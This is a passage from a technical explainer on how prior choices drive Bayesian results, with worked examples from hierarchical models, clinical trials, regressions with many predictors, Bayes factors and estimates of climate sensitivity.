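This is a problem because the data can't rule out values of σ near zero. Sampling noise could in principle explain all the differences between schools, so the likelihood at σ = 0 is positive whatever the estimates are. The likelihood is therefore almost constant for small values of σ, and the prior alone determines how much probability they get. The next table shows the effect on the eight schools.

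| Prior | Posterior probability that σ is below 1 point |
|---|---|
| Uniform on σ | 0.10 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) on σ² | 0.50 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on σ² | 0.60 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.000001, 0.000001) on σ² | 0.76 |

Making ε smaller pushes the answer further towards zero, even though it appears to make the prior vaguer. The posterior does not stabilize as ε shrinks, because more and more prior probability moves to tiny values of σ.

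The choice also affects the estimates for individual schools. The school with the highest estimate, 28 points, has a standard error of 15. The model shrinks that estimate to about 14 points if σ is 10, and to 7.8, practically the average of all eight schools, if σ is 1. An analyst using the inverse-gamma prior could report that coaching works equally well everywhere and believe that this conclusion came from the data.

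### Half-Cauchy and half-normal priors

Gelman recommended putting the prior on σ itself. A uniform prior works well for the eight schools, but not for the first three schools alone. For J groups, the likelihood at large σ falls only in proportion to 1/σ^(J − 1). With three groups and a uniform prior, the posterior has a very long right tail that includes standard deviations above 100 points, although Gelman puts the realistic maximum at about 100. With two groups, the tail has infinite area, so there is no valid posterior.

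For small numbers of groups he proposed a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(σ² + A²). The density is nearly flat near zero, so it doesn't favour tiny values as the inverse-gamma does, and it declines gradually beyond the scale A. With A = 25, the density at 10 points is 86% of its value at zero, and at 100 points it is 6%. For the three schools, this prior removed much of the unrealistic tail and left the posterior at lower values almost unchanged. Polson and Scott (2012, *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*) also argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default.

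Half-normal priors are also flat near zero but have much shorter tails. With a scale of 1, a half-normal gives a 0.3% chance of a value above 3, while a half-Cauchy gives about 20%. The short tail helps when there are few groups and the analyst knows roughly how large σ can be. Gelman had moved from half-Cauchy priors to a half-normal with scale 1, according to *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on his blog.

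Whether that default is weak depends on the units and the data. It was too weak for the log odds of sensitivity in three studies. It would be far too strong for SAT coaching measured in points, because it would practically exclude a σ of 10, which the data support fairly well.

### A drug trial for ear infections

The wrong hyperprior can also distort a treatment effect, as in a trial of 50 children with middle-ear infections. Researchers checked each child for a bacterium up to five times, giving 220 observations. Some children received a placebo, and others received the drug with low or high compliance. Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression in which each child has its own baseline, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They put the hyperprior on the precision τ = 1/σ².

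They compared five hyperpriors: gamma(0.01, 0.01), gamma(1, 2), a half-normal, a half-Cauchy and gamma(9, 0.5). They considered the last unreasonable because it is concentrated around a precision of 16, which means that children hardly differ. The posterior mean of τ was 13.8 under gamma(9, 0.5) and between 0.36 and 0.44 under the other four.

Only the gamma(9, 0.5) prior triggered the power-scaling alert, with a prior sensitivity of 0.10 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.13 for τ. Kurtek and Bharath had earlier identified the same problem by comparing posteriors under different priors, whereas the alert required only one fit. The gamma(0.01, 0.01) prior on the precision is the same as an inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) prior on the variance, yet it triggered no alert. Gelman's warning concerns data that are compatible with almost no variation, and these children clearly differed, so the result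 doesn't contradict it.

The treatment effects triggered no alert under any hyperprior, but they varied considerably between hyperpriors. The table gives the effects as changes in the log odds of finding the bacterium, with posterior standard deviations in brackets.

| | gamma(0.01, 0.01) | gamma(9, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, low compliance | −1.55 (0.92) | −1.14 (0.45) |
| Drug, high compliance | −1.01 (0.92) | −0.66 (0.46) |
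| Prior sensitivity of either effect | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The effects shrink because a logistic model with individual baselines estimates the change in a single child's odds. The change in the average across children is smaller, by a factor of roughly √(1 + 0.35σ²). The data mainly determine the average, so when the assumed variation is small, a smaller individual effect is enough to match it. Going from τ = 0.36 to τ = 13.8 should multiply the effects by about 0.72, which turns −1.55 into −1.12, close to the −1.14 in the table.

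The standard deviations fall even more, to about half. If children barely differ, repeated checks on the same child count almost as much as checks on different children. This is a milder form of the engineer's mistake in the device example, treating 100 repeats of each test case as independent trials. The low-compliance effect is 1.7 standard deviations from zero under the reasonable hyperprior and 2.5 under the unreasonable one, so a bad hyperprior makes the drug's effect look smaller but much better established.

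The diagnostic misses this because it changes the prior only slightly, and even raising the prior to a very different power would leave the peak of gamma(9, 0.5) at 16. It can flag the hyperprior as influential, but it can't show how a different hyperprior would change the treatment effects. When a variation parameter triggers an alert, the analyst should therefore refit the model under a different hyperprior, even if every other quantity looks stable.

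### Which priors to scale

In the trial, Kallioinen and colleagues scaled the hyperprior on τ but not the normal distribution of the children's baselines, which also depends on τ. With 50 children, squaring that distribution would introduce the unwanted factor described earlier, here 1/σ⁵⁰, which would overwhelm any reasonable hyperprior.

Users have to make this selection themselves. In the Stan forum thread *Power-scaling only top level prior in priorsense*, kgoldfeld asked how to do it and was told to include only the chosen priors in the log prior that the model stores, or to store each prior separately and select from them later. According to *Priorsense 1.1.0 now on CRAN*, users of the brms modelling package can also choose priors by tag, a feature added to priorsense in April 2025.

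The antibody notebook shows that the priors selected for a sensitivity check can easily exclude the one that matters. For the model with weak hyperpriors, Gelman and Vehtari report a prior sensitivity of 0.102 for the prevalence, twice the alert threshold. But the log prior in their code contains only the normal(4, 2) priors on the two means, not the hyperpriors on σ_γ and σ_δ. The alert correctly indicates that the prevalence depends on prior assumptions, but revising the prior on the means would leave the hyperpriors, the main cause of the 16%, unchanged.

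In the pooled model with the revised data, with the calibration results treated as the prior, the prevalence had a sensitivity to that prior of only 0.030. No alert appeared, because raising the prior to a different power does not relax the assumption that all studies have the same error rates.

In a hierarchical model, doubling the likelihood's exponent is like doubling the observations within each group, not the number of groups. The likelihood in the notebook covers only the 3,330 residents' tests, and under the weak hyperpriors the prevalence has a likelihood sensitivity of just 0.010. Testing more residents would therefore hardly have narrowed the prevalence estimate, whereas more studies of the test's sensitivity would have made the estimate less dependent on the hyperprior.

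## Many vague priors that are informative together: regression with many predictors

Analysts often give each coefficient in a regression its own vague prior, chosen without regard to the others. Priors that each look harmless can together be strongly informative about the predictions, and they usually become more so with each added predictor.

### Adding up vague coefficients

Suppose every coefficient in a logistic regression has an independent normal(0, 10) prior and every predictor equals 1. The log odds are then the sum of the coefficients, so with p predictors their prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10√p. The predicted probability lies between 1% and 99% only when the log odds lie between −4.6 and 4.6.

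| Predictors | Standard deviation of the log odds | Prior chance of a probability between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 10 | 32 | 12% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.7% |

If the event is the failure of a device, the priors on 100 predictors imply a 48% chance that the failure probability is below 1% and a 48% chance that it is above 99%. Hardly anyone would believe this before testing the device. Narrower priors have the same problem once there are enough predictors. With normal(0, 1) priors on 100 coefficients, the chance that the failure probability lies between 1% and 99% is 35%, the same as with a normal(0, 10) prior on one coefficient.

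Linear regression has a similar problem. Suppose the predictors are independent, the predictors and the noise all have standard deviation 1, and each coefficient has a standard normal prior. The predictors then contribute S = β₁² + … + βₚ² to the outcome's variance and explain a share R² = S/(S + 1) of it. Since S has a prior mean of p, the prior mean of R² is close to p/(p + 1) when there are more than a few predictors.

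| Predictors | Prior median of R² | Central 90% of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.004 to 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.987 to 0.992 |

With 15 predictors, this prior gives a probability of about one in four million that they explain less than half of the variance. An analyst who only meant that each coefficient is probably between −2 and 2 has unintentionally all but ruled out a model with modest explanatory power. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, warn that independent priors on the coefficients are therefore not a safe default.

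### Concentration of measure

The range of R² narrows because S is a sum of many independent terms. High and low terms largely cancel, so the total stays close to its average. The standard deviation of S is √(2p), which is 14% of the average for 100 coefficients and 1.4% for 10,000. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure: a quantity that depends on many independent variables, but not much on any one of them, is almost constant.

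The prior density is still highest where all the coefficients are zero, but very little volume lies near that point. In 100 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by 10% leaves only 0.003% of its volume. Flat priors have the same defect. In *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, Cousins (2018) warns physicists that such priors push probability away from the origin and towards the boundary. He also quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who called the casual use of seemingly uninformative priors "a dangerous practice in high dimensions".

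### One observation and many coefficients

In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) illustrate this with an extreme case, a regression with many coefficients and a single observation. For example, there could be 100 coefficients with standard normal priors. The observation measures one weighted sum of them, with unit noise and weights whose squares add up to 1. If the observation is 3, the posterior for that weighted sum is centred on 1.5. The observation carries no information in the other 99 directions, so the posterior there is the same as the prior.

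An analyst in this position knows almost nothing about the coefficients. Yet the prior gives 95% probability to a coefficient vector with a length between 8.6 and 11.4, and the observation moves that range by less than 0.1. The posterior is confident about the length only because the prior was. (Gelman and colleagues give the radius of this sphere as 1. For coefficients with unit variance it is about √p, which doesn't affect their argument.)

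They conclude that analysts can judge a prior only together with the likelihood it is used with. Their main example has a single parameter. A published study of about 3,000 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have girls, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the true difference is positive is 99.2%. But the share of girls among births is very stable, and known differences between groups are about half a point or less. A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimate to 0.2 points and the probability of a positive difference to about 64%. The same uniform prior would be fine in a study of differences of 5 points or more, which a sample of 3,000 can detect.

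Gelman and colleagues argue that a prior can reasonably depend on the likelihood, because every prior is an approximation and the likelihood determines which of its details matter. They are replying to the traditional objection that a prior should express what people know before the measurement, so it shouldn't depend on how they measure. They recommend simulating data from the prior and checking whether the results look like data the analyst could expect to see. This test works well for regression because people know far more about plausible outcomes than about plausible sets of 100 coefficients. Simulating from the logistic model above would immediately show that nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

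### Jeffreys prior with 26 decay rates

The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for deriving an uninformative prior from the likelihood:

p(θ) ∝ √det g(θ)

Here g is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how easily data can distinguish neighbouring parameter values. The prior gives more weight to regions that contain more distinguishable values. For the failure rate of the device, the rule gives Beta(½, ½). After 100 trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 1% is 0.84, compared with 0.64 under the uniform prior, so two priors intended to be neutral can give different results even in a model with one parameter.

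The results can be much worse with many parameters. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2023) studied a model of a radioactive source containing equal amounts of d substances, each with its own decay rate, so the expected reading is the average of d exponential curves. They analysed one set of 26 readings, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, using different values of d.

The posterior under the Jeffreys prior fitted the data reasonably well with 3 rates, but with 26 rates its average prediction was more than 20 noise standard deviations from the best-fitting curve. That distance combines all the readings, and is equivalent to missing each one by about four standard deviations. The experiment's expected information about the parameters fell below one bit, the amount in the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

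Abbott and Machta trace the bias to combinations of rates that change the readings by much less than the noise, which account for most directions in the 26-dimensional space. Jeffreys prior weights each region by its volume, which includes its length in these directions. The lengths multiply, so a region that is slightly longer in each of them gets far more weight.

They use a cone to make this precise. Suppose one parameter, θ₁, runs along the cone and has a visible effect, while 25 others run across it and have none. The width of the cone grows in proportion to θ₁, so the prior on θ₁ is proportional to θ₁²⁵. If the data put θ₁ at 10 with a standard error of 1, the prior favours 12 over 10 by a factor of 95. The 25 parameters with no visible effect therefore pull the posterior mean up to near 12, which is two standard errors too high.

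More data would eventually fix this, but the amount needed is unrealistic. Repeating an experiment M times improves its resolution by a factor of √M. Scientific models commonly have directions that are 10¹⁰ times less important than the main one, so resolving them would take 10²⁰ repetitions.

Abbott and Machta instead prefer the prior that maximises the expected information from the planned experiment. This prior ignores directions too short to detect, and in their decay model the expected information did not fall as they added parameters beyond the third. But it is hard to compute, usually puts all its weight on separate points, and changes with the amount of data the experimenters plan to collect.

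Statisticians had not recommended Jeffreys prior for such models. According to Cousins, Jeffreys noted difficulties with more than one parameter, and later "reference" priors require the analyst to rank the parameters by importance. Abbott and Machta also tried an ordinary prior in which the logarithm of each rate is standard normal. It did better than Jeffreys prior but still deteriorated as the number of rates grew. This is at least partly because the expected reading is an average of 26 independent curves, so before any data, the prior fixes its value at time 1 to within about 0.05, half the noise in a single reading.

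### Sharing out the explained variance

A simple fix for linear regression is to divide each coefficient's prior standard deviation by √p. This keeps the average of S at 1 however many predictors there are, but the prior for R² still becomes more concentrated as predictors are added. With 100 predictors, 90% of it lies between 0.44 and 0.55. The prior is now centered on a moderate value instead of an absurd one, but it is still far too narrow.

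*Bayesian Regression Using a Prior on the Model Fit* (2016) instead starts from R² and works back to the coefficients. In the version that Kallioinen and colleagues use, R² gets a beta prior, and τ² = R²/(1 − R²) is the total variance from the predictors relative to the noise. A Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1, divides this total among the coefficients. Coefficient k then has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance

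σ² φₖ τ² / sₖ²

where σ² is the noise variance, φₖ is the coefficient's share and sₖ is the standard deviation of its predictor. The method is known as R2-D2, for "R²-induced Dirichlet decomposition". A new predictor takes its share from the same total, so the prior on R² does not change.

This matters even more in multilevel models. *Intuitive Joint Priors for Bayesian Linear Multilevel Models* (2022), which extends R2-D2 to them, notes that letting an intercept and p coefficients vary across L groups adds (p + 1)L parameters. With 10 predictors and 50 groups, that is 550 more parameters whose priors have a combined effect.

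R2-D2 replaces many unexamined choices with a few explicit ones, but the conclusions can be sensitive to those too. The analyst must choose the beta prior and the Dirichlet's concentration, which determines how evenly the coefficients share the variance. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (2023) used concentrations from 0.2 to 10 in different case studies. A concentration of 0.2 with 60 predictors spreads the variance about as widely as if 11 predictors shared it equally and the rest had none, while a concentration of 10 with 50 predictors is equivalent to about 46 sharing it equally.

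Global–local shrinkage priors are another remedy. They give each coefficient a normal prior whose standard deviation is the product of a global scale shared by all coefficients and a local scale specific to that coefficient. A small global scale pulls all coefficients towards zero, but a coefficient with a large local scale can avoid most of this shrinkage. In the horseshoe prior, the local scales have half-Cauchy distributions. The horseshoe+ prior multiplies each local scale by a second half-Cauchy factor, which gives even heavier tails.

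Those tails also make an extreme value likely when there are many local scales. Gelman and colleagues note that a half-Cauchy with scale 1 exceeds 50 about 1.2% of the time, which they consider unrealistic for reasonably scaled parameters. With 100 local scales, the chance that at least one exceeds 50 is 72%. The global scale can compensate, so its prior deserves the closest check. A shrinkage prior also doesn't protect against a wrong likelihood. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (Arashi, 2026) combines the horseshoe+ with Student t errors, because a few extreme observations can distort the coefficients when the model assumes normal noise.

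Riha and colleagues argue that a good joint prior often makes it unnecessary to choose a smaller model. In their experiments, large models whose prior predictions stayed stable as components were added usually predicted new data at least as well as selected smaller models did. They suggest that when dropping predictors improves the predictions, the analyst should suspect the prior first.

They also give a case where sharing is a mistake, a randomised trial in which researchers have separate knowledge about the effect of the treatment. If the treatment has to share a fixed total with the other predictors, recording each patient's age and weight shrinks the drug's expected effect, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug. Riha and colleagues got better predictions from a prior that left the treatment coefficient out of the sharing.

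### Crime in 47 US states

Kallioinen and colleagues tested R2-D2 on data from 47 US states in 1960, with 15 predictors of the crime rate. They compared two priors on R², beta(3, 7) and beta(0.45, 1.05). Both have a mean of 0.3, but the first is much more concentrated. The probability that R² exceeds 0.72 is 0.3% under the first prior and 13% under the second.

| | beta(3, 7) | beta(0.45, 1.05) |
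|---|---|---|
| Posterior median of R² (standard error) | 0.42 (0.14) | 0.72 (0.12) |
| Prior sensitivity | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood sensitivity | 0.57 | 1.32 |
| Predictive score (standard error) | −326.7 (4.4) | −318.9 (4.4) |
| Effective number of parameters | 5.2 | 11.6 |

The probability that these predictors explain more than half of the variation in crime is about 28% under the first prior and 97% under the second, assuming each posterior is roughly normal with the standard error as its standard deviation.

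The power-scaling diagnostic flagged a problem from the first fit alone, since 0.17 is well above the 0.05 threshold, but it could not show which prior was better. To compare the priors, Kallioinen and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each state from the other 46 and adds up the log probability densities. The second prior scored 7.8 points higher, so on average it gave the omitted state's crime rate a density about 18% higher. Riha and colleagues treat models as possibly indistinguishable when their scores differ by up to 4 points, which is less than the difference here.

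The comparison omits the standard error of the difference. It can't be calculated from the two standard errors of 4.4 alone, because both scores come from the same states and are strongly correlated. The second prior, which gives the higher R², still has the better score, but with 47 states and 15 predictors a careful report would give the R² under both priors.

### Checking the coefficients one at a time

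Changing one prior at a time would not reveal how informative the priors in the logistic example are together. Replacing one of the 100 normal(0, 10) priors with normal(0, 1) lowers the standard deviation of the log odds only from 100 to 99.5 and leaves the chance of a probability between 1% and 99% at 3.7%. Replacing all 100 raises that chance to 35%.

Looking at the posteriors one at a time can fail in the same way. Suppose that 100 coefficients have independent, equally wide posteriors, and a change in the priors moves each of them up by 0.1 posterior standard deviations, well below the shift of about 0.3 that triggers an alert. The sum of the coefficients then moves by a full standard deviation of its own posterior, because the shifts add up while the uncertainties partly cancel. This is another reason to check joint quantities such as R² and the predictions.

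Power-scaling usually changes all the priors at once, which catches such joint effects but makes the importance weights more variable. Each draw's weight is the product of one factor per coefficient, so small differences multiply. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the draws, for coefficients with normal priors and data too weak to shift the posterior away from the prior.

| Coefficients | α = 1.01 | α = 1.1 | α = 2 |
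|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 96% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 66% | 0.00006% |

The default diagnostic, with α at 0.99 and 1.01, therefore still works with 100 coefficients. Doubling the strength of all their priors would leave most of the weight on a few of the 4,000 draws. The weight is less concentrated when the data constrain the coefficients tightly. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which compares approximations for regressions with shrinkage priors, likewise predicts that the tail measure k will rise with the number of dimensions, because it gets harder for one distribution to cover the regions where another is dense. When the weights fail, Kallioinen and colleagues use moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to resemble the new posterior.

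### Bayes factors and the width of the prior

A vague prior on even one parameter can determine the result of a comparison between two models. The evidence for a model, p(y), is the denominator in Bayes' rule and equals the likelihood averaged over the prior. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the evidence for two models.

Suppose an estimated effect is 3 with a standard error of 1. One model sets the true effect to zero, and the other gives it a normal(0, s) prior. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

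exp[4.5 s²/(1 + s²)] / √(1 + s²)

| Prior standard deviation s | Posterior mean of the effect | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.09 |

When s increases from 10 to 1,000, the estimate hardly changes, but the evidence goes from almost 9 to 1 for an effect to 11 to 1 against it. Widening the prior spreads the same probability over a longer range, so less of it lies near 3, where the likelihood is high. Each tenfold widening divides the evidence for an effect by about ten, and Gelman and colleagues give the same figure for a change from 100 to 1,000. With ten coefficients, widening every prior tenfold divides the evidence by about ten billion.

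More data doesn't remove this factor, although strong data can outweigh it. Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, give a ten-parameter example with very precise data. Narrowing its prior standard deviations from 1 to about 0.03 leaves the posterior practically unchanged but multiplies the evidence by about 10¹⁵.

*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* defends this dependence by arguing that the prior is part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes the question. This argument is reasonable when a theory predicts the size of the effect. A prior with s = 1,000 predicts effects of hundreds of standard errors, and an estimate of 3 is evidence against that prediction. But if someone chose 1,000 only to seem neutral, the Bayes factor tests a claim they never meant to make. Gelman and colleagues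 conclude that users of Bayes factors must be ready to defend every detail of their priors.

The natural check is to plot the Bayes factor against the width of the prior, which normally takes a new fit for every width. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* gets the whole curve from one additional fit. The analyst first computes the Bayes factor at one width, γ₀, in the usual way. The additional fit treats the width γ as unknown and gives it a uniform hyperprior over the range of interest. The posterior density of each width is then proportional to the evidence at that width, so

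BF(γ) = BF(γ₀) × p(γ | y) / p(γ₀ | y)

In the example above, the posterior density at a width of 100 would be 10.5% of the density at 10. Multiplying the Bayes factor of 8.6 at 10 by 0.105 gives 0.90, as in the table.

The method estimates the two densities by averaging ratios of prior densities over the draws. The likelihood cancels in these ratios. In a test using an experiment on whether smiling makes cartoons funnier, the estimates stayed within 1% to 2% of the known exact Bayes factors, while ordinary density smoothing was off by up to 10% to 20% at the ends of the range. An error in the starting Bayes factor shifts the whole curve, and the estimates become unreliable at widths that the data make very improbable. The method also handles only a few prior settings at once. This limit matters less in regression, because many coefficients often share one scale.

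Hu and McEwen reweight existing draws instead of refitting the model. On a cosmology problem, this was about 3,000 to 6,000 times faster. In their ten-parameter example, reweighting failed for the one prior that was narrower than the likelihood, and a diagnostic k above 0.7 correctly indicated the failure.

Researchers applied the density-ratio method to nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence of precognition. The Bayes factor for a real effect was above 100 at almost every prior width up to 2, so the conclusion looked very robust to the choice of width. The researchers then averaged over 36 models, most of which allowed for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to get published more often. The Bayes factor dropped to about 1 or below across the range of widths. Varying the width could not have revealed this problem, because the mistaken assumption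 was about how the results had reached the journals, which is part of the likelihood.

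## The chance of extreme warming: priors on climate sensitivity

Even a model with one unknown can have more than one flat prior, because a prior that treats all values of a quantity as equally plausible does not treat all values of its reciprocal as equally plausible. The choice of flat prior has mattered a great deal for climate sensitivity, S, the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Analysts who use the same evidence but different flat priors can reach very different probabilities of extreme warming.

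### Two flat priors for one planet

A doubling of carbon dioxide traps extra heat, about 4 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. This is the forcing, F. As the planet warms, it radiates more heat to space, and the feedback parameter λ is the increase per square metre for each degree of warming. Warming stops when the extra loss matches the forcing, so

S = F / λ

Climate scientists usually give λ a minus sign, but here it is positive. If λ is 1.3, the planet warms by 3.1 °C. Changes in clouds, water vapour and ice can make λ smaller, and halving it doubles the warming.

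An analyst who claims to know nothing could give equal probability to equal ranges of λ or to equal ranges of S, but not both. If λ has density p(λ), then S has density p(F/S) × F/S², by the change-of-variables rule. A flat prior on λ is therefore a prior on S proportional to 1/S², with four times the density at 3 °C as at 6 °C. A flat prior on S is a prior on λ proportional to 1/λ², which is concentrated near zero. The table compares the two priors, with S limited to 1–20 °C in both.

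| | Flat in λ | Flat in S |
|---|---|---|
| S below 2 °C | 53% | 5% |
| S above 4.5 °C | 18% | 82% |
| S above 6 °C | 12% | 74% |

Neither column seems to represent ignorance. Power-scaling doesn't help to choose between them, because its result depends on which variable the program uses. If the prior is flat in λ, a program that works with λ gives a prior sensitivity of zero, as with any flat prior. In a program that works with S, the same prior is proportional to 1/S², and lowering α from 1 to 0 turns it into the flat prior on S.

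### How the upper cut-off determines the tail

Climate records mostly constrain λ, and very high values of S all correspond to λ close to zero. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) approximates the evidence from historical warming as a normal curve for λ, centred on 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55. At λ = 0 this curve has 15% of its peak height. The likelihood therefore stays above 15% of its peak for all S above 4 °C, even at 1,000 °C.

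A flat prior on S with no upper limit would then give a posterior with infinite area, so the analyst has to choose a limit. The next table shows how much that choice matters for this one line of evidence.

| Upper limit on S | Chance that S exceeds 6 °C, prior flat in S | Chance that S exceeds 6 °C, prior flat in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 41% | 14% |
| 20 °C | 64% | 19% |
| 100 °C | 87% | 21% |

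If the prior is flat in S, raising the upper limit on S from 10 to 100 °C more than doubles the chance of extreme warming without any new data. The limit matters much less if the prior is flat in λ, because all values of S above 20 °C correspond to the small range of λ below 0.2.

The full calculation behaves in the same way. In *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, Lewis (2025) points out that with a flat prior from 0 to 20 °C, Sherwood and colleagues' historical evidence gives a median of 8.5 °C and a 95% upper limit of 18.6 °C. The prior alone has a 95% upper limit of 19 °C, so the data barely lower it.

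### Should the prior depend on the question?

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, drew attention to how strongly such choices of prior affect the results. They proposed letting the prior depend on the question, by making it flat in whichever quantity is being estimated, whether that is S or another.

This rule is clear, but it gives inconsistent answers. "S exceeds 6 °C" and "λ is below 0.67" describe the same event. With the historical evidence and a limit of 20 °C, a person asking about S would give it a 64% chance and a person asking about λ would give it 19%. An insurer who accepted both answers could lose money whether or not S exceeds 6 °C.

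In the blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan accepted that natural-looking descriptions of ignorance can lead to markedly different results, especially when the evidence is weak. He and Julia Hargreaves rejected the flat prior on S and argued in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) that it has unacceptable properties. The paper's abstract, which Curry (2011) reproduced in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, also noted that most recent estimates put the chance of S above 6 °C at more than 5%. Nicholas Lewis made a similar objection in Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), arguing that a prior flat in S does not show what someone with no initial knowledge of S would learn from a study.

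Leaving the prior unstated does not avoid the problem either. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, showed that many estimates produced by informal methods amount to Bayesian calculations with a hidden prior. For example, drawing values of λ from a normal curve around its estimate and dividing F by each one gives the same answer as a flat prior on λ.

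Annan and Hargreaves had already shown a more productive way to reduce the tail in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity* (2006). They started from an estimate with a 95% range of 1 to 10 °C and combined it with independent evidence, which lowered the chance that S exceeds 4.5 °C to below 5%. The tail shrinks because the likelihoods multiply. In Sherwood and colleagues' approximation, the likelihood at λ = 0 is 15% of its peak for the historical evidence and 1.3% for the evidence from physical processes. The product of the two likelihoods is only 0.2% of its own peak there, so the cut-off on S matters far less.

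### The 2020 assessment

Sherwood and colleagues applied this approach on a much larger scale for the World Climate Research Programme. They combined three lines of evidence.

- Process evidence comes from observations and detailed models of six feedbacks, including clouds, water vapour and surface ice. Added together, they give λ = 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44.
- Historical evidence compares the warming since the nineteenth century with the forcing that caused it. The main difficulty is that aerosols (fine particles, many of them from pollution) have offset an uncertain part of the greenhouse forcing.
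- Paleoclimate evidence comes from a cold period, the Last Glacial Maximum about 20,000 years ago, and a warm one, the middle of the Pliocene about 3 million years ago.

(Their S is the warming implied by the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. They estimate that the full equilibrium warming is about 6% higher.)

The baseline calculation gives each feedback its own flat prior, which makes the prior on the total λ flat too. The median of S is 3.1 °C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. This baseline is meant as a transparent starting point, not a best estimate, and later calculations vary its assumptions.

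| Calculation | 5% | 17% | Median | 83% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, flat in λ | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Flat in S | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Without historical evidence | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Without the warm period | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Without the cold period | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
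| Without either period | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Flat in S, without process evidence | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Some likelihoods with fatter tails | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

With all the evidence included, switching to the flat prior on S raises the median by only 0.4 °C, but it more than doubles the chance that S exceeds 4.5 °C, from about 7% to 17% (interpolated between the published percentiles).

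Sherwood and colleagues consider the flat prior on S hard to justify. A total λ near zero requires the six feedbacks to cancel, so using this prior means assuming in advance that they offset each other. In their version, each feedback has a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the other five. An analyst who learned something about ice would then become more confident about clouds, although nothing connects the two. A prior on the total that looks reasonable therefore implies an absurd relation between the parts, the reverse of the problem with many regression coefficients, where reasonable-looking priors on the parts implied an absurd total. The argument seems convincing, and it is a better reason to prefer the flat prior on λ than any appeal to ignorance.

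### Leaving out whole lines of evidence

Removing a line of evidence is the extreme case of weakening a likelihood, equivalent to raising that evidence's part of the likelihood to the power zero. The lower end of the range for S drops most when the evidence from historical warming is removed, because low values of S are hard to reconcile with that warming. The upper end depends mostly on evidence from the distant past, particularly on how much the planet cooled in the last ice age.

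Evidence from either period can partly substitute for evidence from the other. Removing either one raises the 95% limit by 0.4 °C, but removing both raises it by 1.7 °C. An analyst who dropped only one item at a time would underestimate how much the conclusion depends on paleoclimate evidence.

The assessment's robust 66% range is 2.3 to 4.5 °C, and its 90% range is 2.0 to 5.7 °C. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, compares the 66% range with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which were 2.0 to 4.5 °C in its fourth report and 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its fifth. The robust range covers the baseline, the flat prior on S and the tests that omit historical evidence or one of the two periods, but not the two rows of the table with the highest 95% limits, 6.4 and 6.9 °C.

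Excluding those rows is defensible, since few experts would discard all knowledge of past climates, but the upper end of the "robust" range depends on excluding them.

These tests weaken evidence, remove it or change the prior, but none of them shifts the central value of a line of evidence. If several lines are centred too high or too low, dropping them one at a time will not show it.

### Do the lines of evidence share errors?

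Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the lines of evidence have unrelated errors. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 2 °C. A second reading from a different kind of thermometer reduces the uncertainty to 1.4 °C, but a second reading from the same one may only repeat its error. An analyst who treats that repeat reading as independent makes the same mistake as the engineer who counted repeated test cases as new trials.

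They looked for errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. Some would partly cancel. For example, if aerosols had less effect than expected in both the historical period and the ice age, the two estimates of S would be wrong in opposite directions.

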